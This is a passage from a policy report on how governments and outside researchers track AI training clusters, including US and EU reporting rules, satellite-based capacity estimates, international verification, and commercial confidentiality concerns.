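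### Bills that would require reports on individual sites

In June 2026 Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version, S. 4727, the next day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), operators of AI sites above 50 MW would have to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) an annual report on the "full range of environmental impacts". The EPA would post the reports online without any confidential commercial information.

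The threshold applies to a single facility or a "connected group", which could include four linked campuses of 40 MW each if they are connected in the way the bill's sponsors intended. The House bill covers infrastructure for training, inference or deployment, which is broad enough that officials would not have to decide what a site is used for.

A company that failed to report would first receive a request to correct the failure. If its report was still missing six months after the deadline, EPA could impose a penalty based on the size of the site and the length of the delay, though the House bill does not specify an amount. Markey's 2024 bill on the same subject, S. 3732, proposed only a voluntary reporting system, without a threshold or penalties.

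Senator Dick Durbin's bill, S. 4213, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, is more specific about energy. It applies to data centres with a peak demand of at least 25 MW, whether or not they run AI. Each year the operator would report:

- energy and water use for every month of the previous year;
- how the site generates any power behind the meter;
- average PUE and a similar ratio for water;
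- expected energy and water use for at least the next five years, with plans to reduce it.

Anyone planning to build a data centre of that size would also have to report its expected energy use and energy sources for its first five years. But operators of existing sites would have to name only the source of their on-site power. An operator that bought all its power from the grid would not have to identify the grid or list its contracts.

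Monthly figures are also more informative than an annual total. A 300 MW cluster that trained a model from April to June at 80 per cent of capacity would use about 175,000 MWh in each of those months. If it then stood half idle, July's figure would be clearly lower. The figures would not show why the load had changed, and they might not change at all if the site switched straight from training to busy inference.

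Operators would send the reports to the state where the site is. If that state had no programme to collect them, operators would report instead to EPA and the Departments of Energy and Agriculture. States with programmes would send the federal government only anonymised and aggregated data, so federal officials would see the records of individual sites only in states without programmes. Local governments could ask to see any report on a site that affected them.

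An operator that negligently failed to report to the federal authorities would pay a fine of $20,000 a day. At Cleanview's lower estimate, a 300 MW cluster earns about $8.2 million a day, so the fine would be about 0.25% of its revenue. A company with something to hide could easily afford that, but most would probably report simply to avoid breaking the law.

A House bill with the same official title, H.R. 9825, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9825 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). That month Senator Mark Warner proposed the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which would require operators to submit data on electricity and water and would deny AI data centres "bonus depreciation". This tax break lets a business deduct most or all of the cost of new equipment in the first year.

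None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who sponsored them, will then control both chambers and may well introduce similar bills. President Trump could veto them.

States can act on their own, and some legislative drafts go further than the federal bills. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* reproduces a draft that would require data centre owners to report to a state energy commission every month. The draft covers sites with at least 500 kW of IT capacity, one fiftieth of the threshold in S. 4213.

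### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

One measure on data centre reporting did pass, as part of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a much larger law on permits for energy and infrastructure. The Senate approved the Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026)), and the House approved it by 249 to 176 on 1 December (WBJB, *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026)). President Trump signed it on 3 December (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026)).

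Most of the debate was about environmental reviews. For data centres, the main change is that they must pay for the new power plants and transmission they need, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. The reporting duty is in section 2114. In the version senators published in September, it applied to a "data center entity", meaning an electricity customer, or group of customers at one location, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that the definition includes AI training and inference, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, but not computers that only support another business, such as those in a car factory.

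商傳媒 reports that the act requires EIA to amend an existing survey, Form EIA-861, to cover computing sites. Utilities use this form each year to report their sales, revenue and number of customers by customer class, such as residential or industrial. Senators negotiated changes to the data centre provisions shortly before the vote, so the definition in force may differ from the September one.

If the amended form treats data centres as a class of customer, it will produce good figures for the electricity they buy from each utility. It may reveal more about individual sites than Form EIA-872, because EIA publishes much of the data from Form EIA-861 by utility. If a rural utility served a single large data centre, the published figure would in effect show that site's annual purchases, unless EIA withheld it. But the figures would leave out Vantage's gas-powered site in Virginia, because the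 utility does not sell the electricity that a site generates for itself, and only EIA-872 could cover that electricity.

Another section of the September text shows how Congress might deal with divided sites. It set a 20 MW threshold for the rules on who pays, and counted together sites under common ownership or control and later phases of the same project, so an owner could not avoid it by building four 10 MW data centres. A register of training clusters could do the same, though it would also need to count together clusters that one developer rents from several owners.

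### Europe's database of data centres

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, already requires operators to report on data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, except those used only for defence or civil protection. Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 specifies what operators must send to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May.

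Operators report the data centre's name, owner, operator and municipality. They also report the installed IT power, the energy used by the whole site and by its computers in the previous year, water use, and how much waste heat they supply to other users. Officials can calculate the power usage effectiveness (PUE) from the two energy figures and compare installed power with actual use.

The regulation covers renewable energy well but other energy sources poorly. An operator must report renewable electricity generated on site separately from electricity bought under power purchase agreements and from certificates, which the EU calls guarantees of origin. This distinguishes physical from contracted supply, which a single "energy source" field would not do. But the operator does not have to name the fuel used to generate the rest of its electricity. Two data centres with no renewable supply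 would look the same on this measure even if one ran on nuclear power and the other on gas turbines.

The regulation is less useful on computing power. Operators report the capacity of their servers on a scale based on a standard test of general-purpose machines, and an official could not convert the result into FLOP/s for AI training. Operators also do not have to report how many AI chips they have or what share of the computing work is training.

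The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU, but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Journalists and campaigners have disputed this confidentiality rule. The largest size class in the published statistics begins at 10 MW, so a frontier training cluster would be in the same class as many ordinary cloud data centres.

The Commission estimates that only about a third of the data centres required to report in the first round did so. The missing sites may differ from those that reported, so the early averages may not be representative. The low response rate also matters for EIA, because even a compulsory survey needs follow-up before its results can serve as a national count.

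### Energy use under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation on them. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the computing resources used for training, the training time, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If a company does not know how much energy it used, it can estimate the amount from the computing resources. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation, but the public cannot.

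The duty applies wherever the company trained the model. Developers of models trained in Texas therefore have to document their energy use for European officials, although no American rule requires this. Companies that release a model openly are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough for the act to class it as a systemic risk.

Most large developers follow the general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a way to comply with the act. The code's transparency chapter includes a documentation form. Developers enter the total training compute, the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, and the training time in both calendar days and "hardware days", with the type of chip. Hardware days are the number of chips multiplied by the number of days they ran.

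The AI Office could work out the size of the cluster from these entries. If a developer entered 90 calendar days and 9 million B200 days, it used an average of 100,000 B200s. Each B200 performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so together they have a computing power of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, two and a half times the executive order's threshold for a cluster. The developer might own many more chips, but the AI Office would know how many it had used for this model.

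The form does not include the cluster's address, its owner or its energy source, so the AI Office cannot use it to estimate emissions. A developer would enter the same number of megawatt-hours whether it trained on the French grid or on simple gas turbines in Mississippi, although the turbines would emit about ten times as much carbon dioxide.

Companies that rent their chips may be unable to give even the energy figure. The form lets a developer enter "not applicable" if its computing supplier has not provided the information it needs, as long as the developer explains what is missing. OpenAI, for example, would need data from Oracle to measure its electricity use at Abilene, though it could make a rougher estimate from the number and type of chips.

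The code also has a chapter on safety and security, under which developers of the most capable models send the AI Office reports on risks, tests and protection against theft. They have to describe their security measures, but not the sites those measures protect. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta did not sign the code. Both still have to meet the act's documentation requirements in another way.

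Developers normally complete the documentation by the time they put a model on the market, which is too late to warn anyone about a training run. The act also requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, because the act presumes that such a model is a systemic risk. Companies plan large runs in advance, so this notice could come before training begins. It must show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, but the act does not require it to identify the cluster.

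### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. They must also describe how they protect unreleased model weights.

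None of these duties covers a cluster's location, owner, energy source or power, so a developer could comply with all of them without revealing which state it trained in. The law does add together the original training and later stages such as reinforcement learning, which settles a question that the Commerce Department's draft left open.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which among other things would have required operators of computing clusters to check the identity of any customer who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to keep records of the customer's payments and purpose. The bill defined a computing cluster in almost the same terms as the executive order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because he thought rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. The later SB 53 kept a compute threshold for models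 but dropped the duties on cluster operators.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and its amended safety duties closely resemble California's. Large developers must also file a statement identifying the company and its principal owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement doesn't cover who owns the hardware, so for Astra, New York would learn who owned OpenAI but not that Oracle owned the chips.

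The omission makes both laws harder to enforce. A state official who doubted a developer's figure for its training compute would have no site data to check it against and no right under either law to ask the cluster's operator. Supporters of the narrower approach can fairly reply that, for now, only a handful of companies train such models and all are well known, but this reply will weaken as cheaper chips let more companies reach the threshold.

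### The United Kingdom and China

Britain has no equivalent of the European database. Large companies must publish their energy use and emissions in their annual reports, but the figures cover the whole company, not individual data centres. Operators that join a voluntary climate change agreement report their sites' energy use in return for a discount on an energy tax. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models under agreements with developers, but no law requires those developers to tell it where they train their models.

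Security legislation may produce a better list of sites. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covers data centres with an IT load of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to identify themselves to a regulator and report serious incidents. Any large training cluster in Britain would be big enough to be on that list.

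China has more ways of collecting this information because the state plans and approves much of the data centre construction. A project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of only 0.57 MW, normally needs an official energy review before construction starts. The applicant must describe the project, its energy sources and its expected consumption. The government has also set efficiency limits for new data centres and targets for renewable electricity in the regions where it wants them built.

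Chinese officials count computing power as well as electricity. In October 2023 six government bodies set a national target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 35 per cent of it "intelligent" computing suited to AI. To measure progress, they need operators to report information about their hardware that neither the American energy survey nor the EU database collects in a usable form. But intelligent computing includes inference as well as training, and the total does not show how much hardware any one developer can use for a single training run. Foreign governments and the public see mostly national and regional totals.

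### The regimes compared

The table sets out what each regime covers. "Power" means electrical power unless the entry mentions computing.

| Regime | Threshold | Location, owner, energy source and power | Who sees data on one site or model | Is training told apart from other use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872, proposed | 1 MW of IT capacity | Site characteristics and energy use. The pilots also covered energy sources | EIA, for statistics only | Unknown |
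| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727, bills | Above 50 MW, AI sites only | Environmental impacts, with no fixed list of the four items | EPA and the public, except confidential commercial information | No |
| S. 4213, bill | 25 MW peak demand | Site and operator, on-site generation and monthly energy use. Energy sources for new sites | The state, or federal agencies if it has no programme. Local governments on request | No |
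| Section 2114 of the 2026 act | Unclear | Electrical load, probably reported by utilities | EIA | No, in the September text |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW of installed IT power | Municipality, owner, renewable supply and installed power | The Commission and the member state | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models, from roughly 10^23 FLOP | None directly. Chip-days give the cluster's average computing power | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
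| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | None | No site data | No site data |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Owners of the developer only | The Department of Financial Services | No site data |
| UK cyber security bill | 1 MW, or 10 MW for in-house sites | Identity of the operator | The regulator | No |
| China's energy review | 5 million kWh a year | Site, applicant, energy sources and expected use | Planning authorities | No |

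The EU comes closest to having all four items, but it holds them in two separate sets of records. If a developer trained a model at a 150 MW site in Finland, the energy database would contain the site's municipality, owner, installed power and renewable supply. The AI Office could obtain the training compute, dates, type of chip and megawatt-hours. Neither set of records would link the model to the site, so an official with access to both would have to guess where the model was trained.

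Adding the database number of each training site to the AI Act documentation would link the documentation to the database. Officials could then check whether the declared energy use was possible for the site and estimate the emissions. The developer would already know the number or could get it from its landlord. Sites outside Europe would have no number, and most frontier models are trained in the United States, where EIA could not release the matching record even if it had one.

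## What can be learned without the companies

Governments hold only partial records of training clusters, but researchers with no official access have mapped many of the largest. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images, local permits, utility documents and company statements to publish estimates for 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. If anyone can look up a fact about a data centre, there is little point in keeping it secret or in requiring the company to report it.

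### How researchers find a site

Epoch AI often learns of a data centre from a news story or announcement that gives only a town or county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large new buildings and confirmed the discovery by comparing them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

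A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a substation nearby. The cooling matters most, because without massive chillers billions of dollars of equipment would overheat, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images often enough to show when builders clear land or finish a roof. To count fans, researchers have to buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

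Permits and other filings can show what a developer plans to build next. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air permit, which lists the number of generators and the power each can supply. Owners often buy enough generators to cover peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer than that. Applications for gas turbines may include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. In Texas, state building filings give expected completion dates. For a ten-building campus that Vantage is developing for Stargate, Epoch AI (2026) adds six months to these dates for installation and testing, and expects the last building to be fully operational in November 2028.

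### From cooling fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI then calculates

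IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead is a correction for heat from power supplies and lighting.

For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) identified 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from 8 September 2025 and judged that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. Across the state line in Mississippi, several gas turbines were in place but not fully connected. By 19 October the turbines looked connected, so Epoch AI took that as the approximate date the first cluster began operating.

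Epoch AI could also estimate power from the chips. SpaceX, whose AI business SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns the chips at Colossus 2, reported about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power" for the site's first cluster in a filing for its stock market listing. Epoch AI took the 210 MW to be the power of the servers alone and added 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW. It treated later expansions in the same way.

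| Estimated date | Server power in the filing | IT power added | Total IT power | What the images suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 239 MW | Chillers for about 200 MW |
| April 2026 | 220 MW | 251 MW | 490 MW | A large new array of coolers in operation |
| June 2026 | Over 400 MW | 456 MW | 946 MW | Cooling for about 850 MW and turbines for about 900 MW |

The widely quoted figure of 946 MW is therefore the company's own figure for its servers, multiplied by 1.14. The images confirmed that the site had enough equipment to make this figure believable. Epoch AI would have estimated about 850 MW from the cooling alone, 10 per cent lower. This is a good result for an outside method, but the more precise number depended on a company's disclosure to investors.

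The estimates also change quickly. In early November Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site above Colossus 2. By the end of the month Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and again ranked the site largest.

### Error and coverage

Epoch AI has been able to compare its cooling model with a known cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. One was a building at Google's Omaha site, where images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

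In other cases the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this range probably understates the error at an unfamiliar site. More generally, Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Suppose it estimates that a site has 130 MW of IT power, about what the servers of an H100 cluster at the 2023 executive order's threshold need. There would be a four-in-five chance that the true figure was between 93 and 182 MW. An official could tell that the site was large but not whether it had crossed the threshold.

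Misidentified equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and calculated a power of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The date a building starts operating is also uncertain. In an image of Abilene from 24 March 2026, the third and fourth buildings looked complete, but there were fewer cars outside them than outside the first two. A month later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which matched the capacity of the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of the third and fourth to 23 May. An observer with only the March image could have dated it two months too early, a serious error for anyone trying to work out what hardware was available for a 90-day training run.

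As of 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It compared the computing power at its listed sites with an estimate of all the AI chips sold. The rest isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and covers the United States better than other countries. Adding smaller sites raises coverage slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives coverage of 44 per cent with 86 sites in September, and the 13 sites added by December raised it by only two percentage points, though the world's total was also growing.

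For a register of frontier clusters, coverage of the very largest sites matters more than this overall share. That coverage is probably much higher, but Epoch AI cannot prove that it has found all of the largest sites.

### Who owns and uses the site

Outsiders can give the coordinates of any data centre they have found, so their main problem with location is the sites they have not found. They can estimate a site's electrical power fairly well, but its computing power less well, because they usually have to infer the type of chip from the owner's purchases.

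Ownership is harder to establish. A permit may name a little-known special-purpose company, and an image shows neither its parent nor its investors. Reporters and researchers can sometimes connect the company to a developer through tax agreements, property records or a contractor's publicity. Even then, they may have identified only the owner of the building. Agreements between AI developers and the cloud companies that rent them chips are often secret. Even for Google's Omaha site, where the chip owner is clear, Epoch AI lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

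### Does a gigawatt cluster reveal its purpose?

Belfield claims that a 1 GW cluster is "really only economical for a frontier training run". If this is right, anyone who can find the site already knows what it is for, so naming it adds little risk.

In late 2026, three sites in Epoch AI's database had at least 1 GW of facility power: Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene. Two of them give some support to Belfield's claim that developers carry out their largest training runs on the largest clusters. OpenAI trained Astra at Abilene, and Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceXAI had moved its training to Colossus 2.

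Epoch AI lists three users at Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming software. So someone who correctly guessed that a model was being trained there would not know whose it was. The Astra run probably needed only about a quarter of Abilene's current capacity, and OpenAI can use the rest for experiments or answering customers' requests.

The first Colossus site, also in Memphis, shows how a cluster's use can change. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates its IT power at 340 MW. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the site's computing capacity, which TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity* puts at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the deal was meant to raise usage limits for subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX*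 (2026). Musk said he could lease the site because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2", as quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

These statements suggest that a cluster built for training now mainly does inference for another company, although Anthropic may also train models there. The buildings and chillers did not have to change. Colossus 1 is about a third of the size Belfield had in mind, so it doesn't directly refute him. But if a site can profitably serve customers at 340 MW, it could probably do so at 1 GW.

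The cost of the hardware gives owners another reason to use a site for both training and inference. Epoch AI puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If they last five years, they lose about $14 million in value every day. A developer that finished a 90-day training run would want to use the chips for the other nine months, and inference brings in revenue. A company that already owns a gigawatt site has good reason to run inference there, although Belfield is right that building inference capacity in several smaller sites closer to customers may be more efficient.

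A cluster's size is therefore good evidence that it can host a frontier run and probably will at some point, but it doesn't show whether a run is under way this month. A public notice that a particular model would train at Abilene from March to May would give an attacker information that satellite images could not.

### Can energy sources be seen from space?

Belfield also claims that satellite images often reveal a site's energy source, and for many sites they do. An image of Abilene from September 2025 showed five gas turbines in place and five under construction. In *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, Epoch AI expects another Stargate site, in Lordstown, Ohio, to use grid power because the former factory there already has a substation.

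An image can show a data centre's power equipment without revealing its primary energy source. Abilene has both turbines and grid substations, and an image cannot show how many megawatt-hours each supplies in a year. At Colossus 2, the turbines are even in a different state from the computers. Observers may detect heat or exhaust from a turbine on the day an image is taken, but they would need many images, or the owner's meter readings, to estimate the turbine's share of the supply.

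Overhead images do not show power contracts, and a power plant near a data centre may not supply it. Microsoft plans a 250 MW solar project in connection with its data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that the solar farm will not supply the data centre, whose main source is natural gas. The project is meant to match some of that gas power with carbon-free electricity elsewhere. Similarly, the location of Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna reactor does not show whether the reactor supplies the campus directly or through the grid under a contract.

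Belfield's conclusion holds for a one-word answer such as "gas" at a site with a visible gas plant, because publishing that answer would tell an attacker almost nothing new. The conclusion does not cover the pipeline that feeds the plant or the number of days its backup fuel would last.

### Does visibility make secrecy or reporting pointless?

The visibility of a very large site greatly weakens the case for keeping its address and approximate electrical power secret. An intelligence service can buy the same images as a research institute and usually has better ones of its own, so a company would protect very little by refusing to tell its government where such a site is.

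The case for a reporting duty is less affected. A government that relied on Epoch AI would have a list of unknown completeness, with start dates that could be wrong by months and power figures that could be wrong by 40 per cent. An owner could supply a better power figure in minutes. The government would also depend on local permit databases, which vary from place to place, and on the priorities of a private organisation. The main commercial alternative is SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its data centre model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The federation adds that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for interpreting the images.

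Outside estimates also make a reporting duty easier to enforce. If a company declared 300 MW but had cooling equipment for 900 MW, an official would have grounds to ask why, even without access to the building. Companies that know this are less likely to understate their capacity.

Outsiders can see some facts about a data centre, but that is no reason to drop the duty to report the facts they cannot see, such as the ultimate owner, the energy contracts, the customer and the dates of a training run. Companies can most plausibly claim that disclosing these facts would cause harm, so a government that asked only for what was safe to publish would mainly get what it could already find out.

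### Watching other countries' sites

A reporting law works only where a government has authority over the owner or the site. For clusters in a rival country, the government has to rely on outside evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much a private institute can learn about a campus in Inner Mongolia, in northern China.

The campus has three zones, and images showed enough cooling for AI in only two of them. Epoch AI treated buildings as operating if it saw coloured fringes on their cooling fans. Some satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so the fringes appear only when a fan is spinning. In other images it found parked cars and water vapour above the cooling towers. It combined these signs with local government notices and estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power in August 2026.

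The estimate of computing power, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI assumed that the site used Huawei's own Ascend chips and that about 76 per cent of the rack space was in use, a rate reported for the surrounding district. If the site had Colossus 2's ratio of computing to electrical power, its 170 MW would support the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. A foreign official who correctly estimated the site's electrical power but was wrong about its chips could therefore overestimate its computing power by a factor of two and a half.

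The United States wants such estimates partly because it restricts chip exports to China and needs to know whether the restrictions are working. A count of sites can help with that, but it doesn't show how China uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses or abuses its computing power without better information, and expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. Military planners may also want such estimates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a future in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, and stability depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the capacity to halt AI development. They think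 visibility is probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

### Checking an international agreement

The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to the news agency ANI. A company or country that slows down risks losing its lead to a rival that only claims to have slowed down, so each has a strong interest in checking what the others do.

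The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because large clusters are detectable, measurable and controlled by few organisations. It outlines a system in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the chips would confirm that the developer had given this notice before granting it access to them.

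If countries declared the location and power of their data centres, other countries could check those declarations against images. Suppose a country declares a site at 300 MW. An estimate of 350 MW from images would be within the normal error, but an estimate of 700 MW would give the other parties good reason to request an inspection. They could also search for large undeclared sites, and finding even one would be more serious than a disputed estimate.

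Nuclear inspections show why it is necessary to check declared sites and also look for undeclared ones. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on material and sites that governments had declared, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. Belfield has proposed a similar agency for AI that would monitor companies and their clusters, starting with remote checks and later trying out audits and inspections. He contrasts it with a proposed body that would certify whether each country regulated AI properly. The monitoring agency would need site declarations much more than the certifying body would.

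The usefulness of the declarations would depend on what the countries agree to limit. Images could provide fairly good evidence of compliance with a ban on new gigawatt sites, since construction takes many months and covers a large area. They would provide much weaker evidence of compliance with a limit of, say, 10^27 FLOP on any training run. A 1 GW site could exceed that limit in 90 days, but its power wouldn't show whether it had, and a developer might divide the run among several sites. A pause in training would be even harder to check if companies kept serving customers, because the chips would keep running and producing heat.

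To check such a pause, inspectors would need evidence from inside the data centre. The UN board suggests tamper-detecting power meters and monitors that record how much data chips exchange over time. These might help to tell training from inference, which needs less communication between chips, but they could not show what the model was learning. More advanced mechanisms built into the chips might prove more. Expert views on developing them range from an estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it is impossible to build a version rival states could trust.

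Countries may also refuse to declare the basic facts. The board warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even a cluster's location or capacity could reveal something of strategic value. Among rivals of the kind Barnett and Scher describe, a list of coordinates that helps inspectors verify an agreement would also help an attacker choose targets if the agreement collapsed.

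## Commercial confidentiality and the security of disclosed information

Companies have reason to keep facts about their data centres private because a competitor might profit from them or an attacker might use them. A precaution against one of these risks can increase the other. For example, if companies report only to a few officials, their rivals learn nothing, but the officials then hold a file that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal.

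### What could a competitor learn?

A company that wants to keep a fact from the public on commercial grounds should be able to show that the fact reveals something valuable, such as costs, capacity or the date of the next model. Competitors and suppliers must not already know the fact, and the harm from publishing it must exceed the public benefit.

DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a Brussels association that represents technology companies, made the industry's case in a response to the European Commission. Its main example was the number of racks, the metal frames that hold servers. It argued that competitors could use the total to work out an operator's hardware and services, especially if the operator published other figures too. The association was objecting to a much longer list of data than Belfield's four items. For those items, the commercial argument is mostly stronger before construction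 than after.

A site's location is most sensitive before the company has secured the land. Suppose it needs 500 acres at $50,000 an acre, or $25 million. If the landowners discover that the buyer plans a data centre with 300 MW of IT power, they might demand five times as much. The extra $100 million would be about 1 per cent of the $11 billion that such a site costs at Epoch AI's cost rates. A competitor that learned the location could also apply for the same grid capacity. Once construction is under way, the site is visible in satellite images and the land is no longer for sale.

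The owner's name has a similar effect on price. A landowner will probably ask an unknown property company for more if they learn that its parent is Google. Once the building is finished, competitors gain little from knowing the parent's name, but another cloud provider could still use the tenant's name to try to win the tenant's next contract. The rent is more sensitive than either name, but Belfield doesn't ask for it.

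Disclosing a company's planned energy source before it signs its energy contracts can weaken its bargaining position. A gas supplier can charge more if it knows the company has bought turbines and has no grid connection. After the company has signed, disclosing that it uses gas doesn't reveal the price it pays. Even a good guess at the price would be of limited use. A site that draws an average of 900 MW uses about 7.9 million MWh a year, so an error of $10 per megawatt-hour changes the estimated annual electricity bill by $79 million. By comparison, servers and networking for one gigawatt of IT power cost about $5.2 billion a year if they last five years.

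Planned power is the most revealing of the four items, because it shows how much computing a company expects to have in two or three years. Nvidia and the local utility may already know the figure, but unlike rivals, they have contracts with the company. Outsiders can estimate a finished site's power from its cooling equipment. They would learn more from the number and type of chips, including which supplier the company relies on.

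Detailed energy figures could reveal more than capacity figures do. Servers usually draw more power in training than in inference, so a competitor with monthly figures might see when a training run ended and guess when the model would be released. An annual total would not show when the run ended.

Disclosure that harms a company does not always harm society. For example, customers who learn that a cloud provider has spare capacity may negotiate a lower price. But publication can also help a few large companies avoid competing. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual concrete makers charged, hoping to increase competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, and economists who studied the case concluded that publication had probably helped the companies coordinate. A public list of every developer's planned capacity might have a similar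 effect.

Actual capacity and energy use are less useful for coordination, and some companies voluntarily publish part of this information. ARI cites a study of thirteen large data centre operators in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, while Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' use separately from that of their other operations. These company-wide disclosures weaken any claim that all such data must be secret, though they don't show that disclosing figures for individual sites would be harmless.

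### Trade secrets and freedom-of-information law

Under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's trade secrets directive has a similar definition. The number of chips in a finished data centre might qualify if the company had told only suppliers who had promised confidentiality, but the address would not.

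Information that is visible from outside a site can still be obtained by improper means. In 1970 a US federal appeals court held that two photographers had used improper means when they took pictures of an unfinished DuPont chemical plant in Texas from the air, although they had broken no aviation law. The plant had no roof yet, so the pictures could have revealed a secret process. Satellite images are now so easy to buy that a court might decide differently. In any case, DuPont was protecting its process rather than the existence of the plant, which was in plain view.

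Trade-secret law also requires that the people who don't have the information could profit from it. Local residents who might oppose a data centre are not competitors, so a company that hides a project only from them would struggle to argue that the project's location is a trade secret.

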